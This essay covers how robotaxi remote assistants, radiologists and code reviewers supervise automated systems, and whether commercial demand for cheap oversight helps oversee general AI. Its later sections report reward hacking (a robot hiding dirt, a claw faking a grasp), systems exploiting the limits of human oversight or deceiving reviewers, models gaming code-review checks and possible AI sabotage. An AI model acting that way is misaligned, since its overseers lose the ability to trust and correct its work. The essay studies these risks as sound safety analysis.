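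Assistants seldom drive the cars. Tesla's assistants can drive them at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report based on questions to seven companies. Some of Waymo's American staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it out of a traffic lane, but Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) says they had never done this outside training. Assistants also help after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, the NTSB reports.

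Distance limits what remote assistants can do in an emergency. At Waymo, the one-way delay between a car and an assistance centre is typically 150 milliseconds if the centre is in the US and 250 milliseconds if it is abroad. A car at 25 mph covers about nine feet in 250 milliseconds, and the assistant then needs time to look at the scene and respond. In the Tempe crash, the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Remote assistants can help when a car has stopped safely and its software can't determine whether to continue, but they can't replace training the software to recognise a pedestrian.

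### How many cars each assistant serves

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. The Chinese company WeRide reported 40 cars per assistant for 2025, up from ten a year earlier, and its rival Pony AI has 20, according to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026). In Saudi Arabia, WeRide still had three cars per assistant. A company may therefore have to pay for much more supervision per car when it first moves to a new place.

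The figure of 43 cars per assistant overstates how independent Waymo's cars are, because it includes cars that are parked or charging. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week. Assuming an average speed of 25 mph, that is 160,000 hours of driving, so only about 950 cars were moving at any moment, or 14 for each assistant on duty.

Staffing figures also do not show how often the cars need help, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office. If each request takes 30 seconds of an assistant's time and assistants are busy half the time, Waymo's 70 assistants could handle about 700,000 requests a week, or one for every six miles driven. The real number may be far lower, but the published figures do not rule out frequent requests.

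Companies don't publish what remote assistance costs either, but staffing figures give a rough estimate. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. At an illustrative $30 an hour, they would cost $353,000 a week, or about 88 cents for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. Putting a driver in every moving car at the same rate would cost $4.8 million a week, nearly 14 times as much. Waymo probably pays less than $30 on average, because about half of its assistants work in the Philippines, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports.

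Besides assistants, robotaxis need people to clean and repair them, retrieve stranded cars and talk to passengers. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 2024 model by Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston in which replacing taxis with robotaxis removes 57 to 76 percent of frontline jobs. Labour was still a significant expense in the model, but how heavily the company used each car mattered more.

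### A wrong answer in Austin

The school-bus incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how remote assistance can fail. On a clear morning, a bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB.

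In this case, the software had made the correct decision before it requested help, and the person changed it to a wrong one. The formula for an imperfect reviewer accounts for such errors by subtracting them from the benefit of a review. The software could then have rejected the advice but didn't. Markey's report cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

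The report also criticises the use of assistants in other countries, who hold driving licences from those countries and have slower connections. Those concerns are reasonable, but they do not seem to explain this mistake, because the assistant was in Novi, Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered, because the car was standing still and the bus's signals were on throughout. The assistant may have had a poor picture, misunderstood the question or answered too quickly.

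Waymo could reduce the harm from such mistakes without hiring better assistants, by making the car treat an answer as evidence and not as an instruction. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 80 percent, and assistants answer this question correctly 95 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

(0.8 × 0.05)/(0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 17 percent

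The car should stay where it is, because waiting another minute costs the company very little, while driving past children could kill one of them. Waiting for the bus to move is safer than asking a second assistant, because both assistants might make the same mistake if the picture is poor.

One incident cannot show how often assistants are wrong, and nobody has published how many of Austin's 24 illegal passes involved an assistant. Waymo's assistants may also have prevented other violations, which would go unrecorded. Still, the incident is strong evidence that a company should measure its assistants' accuracy as carefully as its software's, especially on questions where one answer is much more dangerous than the other.

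### Fewer readings in breast screening

A medical example, the MASAI trial, had a better result. Swedish breast-screening centres randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to one that used software. The software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists then read those with the highest scores, and one read the rest, with the software's findings available to them. In results published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, the procedure with software needed 44 percent fewer readings and found more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0), with almost no increase in false positives.

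This is much stronger evidence than the road incidents, because the centres assigned the women at random. Some of the additional cancers detected might never have harmed the patient, so the gain in health is probably smaller than the gain in detection. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and the saving came from using a second reading only where the risk was highest.

Radiologists who read mammograms have time set aside for the task and do not have to answer within seconds. A nurse on a busy ward who already ignores many false alarms is in a worse position to catch a monitor's mistakes, so a company should not assume that human review would work as well on the ward.

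### Who pays for the reviews, and for how long

Training is mostly a one-off cost, whereas reviews cost money for as long as people use the system. The system described earlier hands over 5 percent of its cases at $2 per review. If $400,000 of additional labels let it hand over only 1 percent with no more errors, they would save $80,000 per million cases and pay for themselves after 5 million. A hospital that built the system for its own 50,000 cases a year would need a century to recover the money, so it should keep paying for reviews. A robotaxi company with 400,000 rides a week and one such case per ride would recover it in about three months.

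Reviews can also offset part of the cost of training. Aurora records its remote-assistance sessions and uses them to improve its product. Each answer in effect labels a case that was difficult for the system, which is the kind of case that active learning selects for labeling. However, the assistant's "No" in Austin would have been a wrong label, so a company has to check the answers before it trains on them.

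The calculation changes when the company that saves on training does not pay for the reviews. Suppose a company sells its monitor to 100 hospitals with 50,000 cases each. It saves $400,000 by not buying the labels, but the hospitals together spend an extra $400,000 on reviews every year. After the first year, the total cost of the extra reviews exceeds the company's savings, but only the hospitals pay it. A hospital could correct this by asking, before it buys, what share of cases its staff will have to review and deducting the cost of those reviews from the price it is willing to pay.

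Oversight can replace training only for errors that the system flags while there is still time to act, and only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system on those cases. Breast screening meets these conditions fairly well, because a mammogram can wait for a second reader. A stopped car can also wait, provided one wrong answer from the reviewer isn't enough to make it move. Uber's test car in Tempe was traveling at 44 mph and could not wait. Uber had not designed its software to handle pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, an ordinary situation, and relied on one operator's attention instead. The car struck and killed a pedestrian.

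## Does commercial demand for cheap supervision help with overseeing more general AI?

Makers of driving software and patient monitors have good reason to pay for methods that let one expert check as much as ten could. Researchers who work on the safety of more general AI, such as language-model agents that write software and do research, also have far more output than they have people to check it. The hopeful view is that both groups need the same methods, so the companies' spending will also help make general systems safe.

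The argument goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which listed five practical problems in preventing accidents with machine learning. One of them was scalable oversight, which means supervising an AI well when human attention is too scarce or too costly to check everything. The paper's example is a robot that cleans offices. A user could judge its work best by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. Engineers therefore rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot trained on those may learn to hide the dirt.

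In an August interview (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*), Dario Amodei said that a robot that asked its owner about every object before throwing it away would always do the right thing, but nobody would sell one because the constant questions would destroy its economic value. A company therefore has to solve some version of scalable oversight before it has a product.

In *Efficient feedback*, Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 paper, says that several of the methods he favours for keeping AI under control need a lot of human feedback. Developers will tend to choose methods that use less feedback while it is expensive, so making it cheaper makes the safer methods more competitive. He calls this a possible "point of alignment" between ordinary AI research and research on control.

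### Learning from a few inspected attempts

Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a way to train programs with limited human evaluation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program gets a score, called the reward, for every attempt at a task. In the semi-supervised version, the program gets a score for only a small share of its attempts, although its designers still judge it on all of them.

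Suppose the robot cleans 1,000 offices and inspectors examine 100 of them thoroughly. Engineers train a separate reward model to predict the inspectors' scores from the robot's sensor data. The reward model then scores the other 900 cleanings, and the robot trains on all 1,000, with less weight on the scores the reward model is less certain about. In a more economical version, which borrows from active learning, the software also selects the cleanings that would be most informative to inspect.

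The software can also learn cheap substitutes for an inspection, and the conditions in which they work. It might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the inspector's score well, and later that a check for visible dirt predicts it nearly as well. If the robot sweeps a mess under the rug, the user is still happy, but an inspector who lifts the rug gives a low score. Because the user's reaction no longer predicts the real reward, Amodei and colleagues expect the robot to learn not to hide messes this way.

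The baseline is a robot that learns only from the 100 inspected cleanings, which would be slow. The goal is to learn almost as fast as if inspectors had examined all 1,000. The researchers suggested starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible in a random 10 percent of attempts. Atari games would come next, including versions in which the program could tamper with the displayed score. The researchers thought the method would probably be useful for reinforcement learning even apart from safety.

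The rug argument works only if inspectors catch the trick. If the robot hides a mess in one cleaning out of 20, 100 random inspections will almost certainly include an example. If it does so in one out of 1,000, the chance is only about 10 percent. But the trick may become more common, because each undetected success earns a good score that reinforces it. An inspector will probably see it eventually, but that helps only if the inspector can recognise it.

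### Is the problem cost or difficulty?

Scalable oversight has since acquired a second meaning. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) notes both that frequent human evaluation is expensive and that some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate easily. Companies with narrow systems mostly face the problem of expense. If the problem with general AI is mostly complexity, their spending may not help much with overseeing it.

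Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that cost is the more central problem. In the case he considers most important, people could judge any one of the system's actions given enough time, but there are far too many actions to judge them all this way. Oversight methods should therefore improve the trade-off between quality and cost. One of his examples is an AI that changes a company's code. An engineer can read the change, the tests and the record of the AI's work, and decide whether the change is good or adds a security hole, without knowing the best way to write it.

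Suppose a company has $1 million to review a million code changes, and its engineers cost $60 an hour. That pays for one minute of review per change. A security hole that takes two hours to find will get through, although finding it would cost only $120. If software picks out the most suspicious 1 percent of changes, the same budget pays for 100 minutes on each, which is still too short. If another tool halves the reading time, an engineer can find the hole in an hour, provided the first tool flagged the right change.

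Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early transformative systems that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would go unnoticed if the project spent its whole budget examining it, but very plausible that it would get past the brief review the company can afford. He accepts that for extremely subtle actions, an adequate check would cost more than the whole budget and so might as well be impossible. If he is right about the early systems, much of the hopeful argument holds, because companies already want better checking per dollar.

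### The advantage of not waiting for approval

Supervision also slows systems down. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, worry that this delay will push companies to supervise AI less. Once an AI makes better strategic decisions than people, a system that acts without consulting anyone is faster than closely supervised competitors. They note that companies have already reduced supervision to a limited extent in high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell too fast for anyone to approve each trade.

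Suppose an AI agent completes a task in 20 steps of ten seconds each, and a person has to spend five minutes approving one of the steps. The task takes 500 seconds, while an unsupervised rival finishes in 200. If better tools cut the approval to 30 seconds, the supervised agent takes 230 seconds, only 15 percent longer than its rival, so skipping supervision is less tempting. But if a later agent needs only one second per step, the same 30-second approval makes the task take two and a half times as long, as it did before the tools improved. Supervision therefore has to get faster as AI does to keep that temptation low.

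A company can also make supervision cheaper by accepting worse supervision, as Uber did when it went from two people in each test car to one. Which kind of saving it chooses depends partly on the penalty it expects for errors. Tallinn and Ngo expect companies to invest too little in safety research because most of the benefit would go to other people. But they think driving companies could help prevent serious failures by sharing recordings of crashes and human takeovers. These recordings make up a tiny fraction of the companies' data, so the companies could share them and keep most of their competitive advantage.

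### Errors that nobody notices

A collision shows that a driving system has made a mistake, and specialists can usually settle a disputed scan. Even narrow systems have exceptions, such as patients whom hospital records labelled healthy because nobody recognised their sepsis. General systems do much more work in which mistakes are hard to detect. According to *Can we safely automate alignment research*, research is easiest to check when it has a number to improve, experimental research is harder, and conceptual research is probably harder still, because often the only test is for people to think about it. A mistaken argument can convince every reader without any event, such as a collision, revealing the mistake.

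The system may also learn to please its evaluator. A pedestrian detector can copy its labellers' mistakes, but it can't try out new behaviour on them. Reinforcement learning from human approval makes any approved behaviour more common, even if it didn't deserve approval. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 review, warns that a system can learn to exploit the limits of human oversight. Tallinn and Ngo give the example of a robotic claw that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to move between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

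If a reviewer catches 90% of bad answers, training on the reviewer's verdicts gradually removes the kinds of error the reviewer catches and leaves the kinds the reviewer misses. The catch rate on the remaining errors could then be close to zero, even though the reviewer is as careful as before. A company that measured the catch rate before training would badly overestimate its protection.

Feedback on general systems is also harder to reuse. A correctly labelled picture can train any number of pedestrian detectors, but a rating of one model's answer is much less useful for the next model, which gives different answers. *Efficient feedback* therefore argues that people may have to supply new ratings for every model and throughout its training. Tallinn and Ngo report that in early experiments with reward models, when people stopped giving new feedback, the systems eventually found undesirable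 behaviour that the reward model still scored highly.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) concludes that for general AI, scalable oversight becomes a question of safety rather than data efficiency or human effort, because people may be unable to tell whether the system is deceiving them. That conclusion applies to systems that can outwit their reviewers. Much of what companies use general AI for today is code and factual writing, which people can still check at some expense.

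### How much accuracy an hour of checking buys

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) measured what people add when they check facts alongside an AI. Careful raters established which of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI rater then searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed with the majority. People recruited online judged the same sentences, and the researchers tested the effect of replacing the AI's verdicts with human ones on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or less.

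The hours in the table are estimates based on the raters' reported pace, assuming 5.5 ratings per sentence.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Wrong verdicts | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 372 | 420 |
| AI | 87.7% | 236 | 0 |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% | 205 | 60 |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 167 | 105 |

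Using people for everything took the most time and gave the worst result. Using them only for the doubtful sentences removed 31 errors and took about two hours per error. With the evidence, they removed 69, at about an hour and a half each. The 60-hour estimate is probably too low because it uses the pace from the full set of sentences, and doubtful ones are likely to take longer. The researchers also chose the 62 percent threshold because it was among the best on these same sentences, so a new set might show a smaller gain.

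The effect of the AI's help depended heavily on its form. Search results and quotations from web pages made people more accurate when the AI was right and did not measurably reduce their accuracy when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they followed it too often, including when it was wrong. After the raters had more practice, their individual accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, and the search results and quotations no longer helped. They were then less accurate when they saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence than when they worked alone.

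*FactReview* (2026) found a larger saving in the review of scientific papers. Unaided reviewers found 5.6 issues per paper in 95.6 minutes, while reviewers using the FactReview software found 9.4 in 24.8 minutes. At an illustrative $60 an hour for reviewers' time and $3.20 per paper for the software's model calls, the cost per issue falls from $17 to $3. Running a paper's experiments raises the software cost to about $14. But the software on its own missed 23 percent of the confirmed issues in human reports, so a reviewer who relied on it completely would miss some issues that people would catch.

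Other results are less encouraging. *READY or Not* (2026), which concerns AI agents in business, cites a review of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In two experiments, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that structured ways of helping human judges did not make them more accurate overall than simply letting them consult a leading model. The methods were simple and the questions had only two possible answers, so more elaborate methods might still work.

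*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows why a company might choose weak checking even when it is wasteful overall. The reviewer in this small experiment was itself a language model. When told that 3 percent of drafts had errors, though the true rate was 30 percent, it often checked nothing, and 22.5 percent of briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. When told the true rate, it let no errors through. The experiment scored both checking and errors in minutes. Checking less saved 21 minutes per draft but led to an average loss of 135 minutes later, because each error that reached the client counted as 600. But a company that bore less than about 95 of those 600 minutes itself would save money by checking less.

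### Code review as a commercial product

Code review is probably the best evidence for the hopeful argument so far. OpenAI has trained an automated reviewer as part of its coding models and runs it on every code change its engineers propose. The company presents it as one layer of its safety work, but it also sells the coding models. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, OpenAI's Maja Trębacz says the aim is for people's ability to verify code to grow as fast as AI's ability to write it. She reports that 80 percent of reactions to the reviewer are positive, but warns that engineers may rely on it too much and that models may learn to game its checks.

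Commercial use also affects what the reviewer reports. OpenAI favours settings in which most comments are useful, so that the reviewer takes up little of engineers' time. This helps prevent alarm fatigue, but the reviewer will probably miss more real faults, possibly including a rare, well-hidden security hole. A company worried about deliberate sabotage by its own AI might want a much more sensitive setting than its engineers would tolerate in daily work.

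*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using in production the oversight protocols that researchers have developed for systems more capable than their overseers. It also identifies no research on scaling human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces. Automated code review is now a commercial product, but the harder oversight methods still seem to be confined to research.

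Commercial demand can help with overseeing more general AI where a skilled person could find the fault given enough time and the buyer eventually suffers for missing it. Companies have their own reasons to fund tools that select doubtful cases, present evidence and save reviewers' time, and safety researchers can use the results. Companies also pay to train reviewers. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports that a project to describe videos in detail needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to bring a new annotator to 90 percent accuracy, and that the training cost more than the annotation itself. People with such skills could also help check general systems, at least in the fields they know.

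The argument fails for errors that reviewers cannot recognise and customers never notice. A system that makes only such errors seems like a good product, so its maker has little commercial reason to look for them. Someone else would have to pay for research into these errors, or a regulator would have to require it.

Commercial data could still make the research cheaper. Bowman and colleagues proposed testing oversight on questions that specialists can answer but that neither non-specialists nor the AI can answer reliably alone. Non-specialists work with the AI, and researchers check their answers against the specialists' answers. In a first trial in 2022, people who could chat with an unreliable model did better than either the model or people working alone. Companies have already paid several doctors to label the same medical images, and those labels could supply the answers for more of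 these tests.
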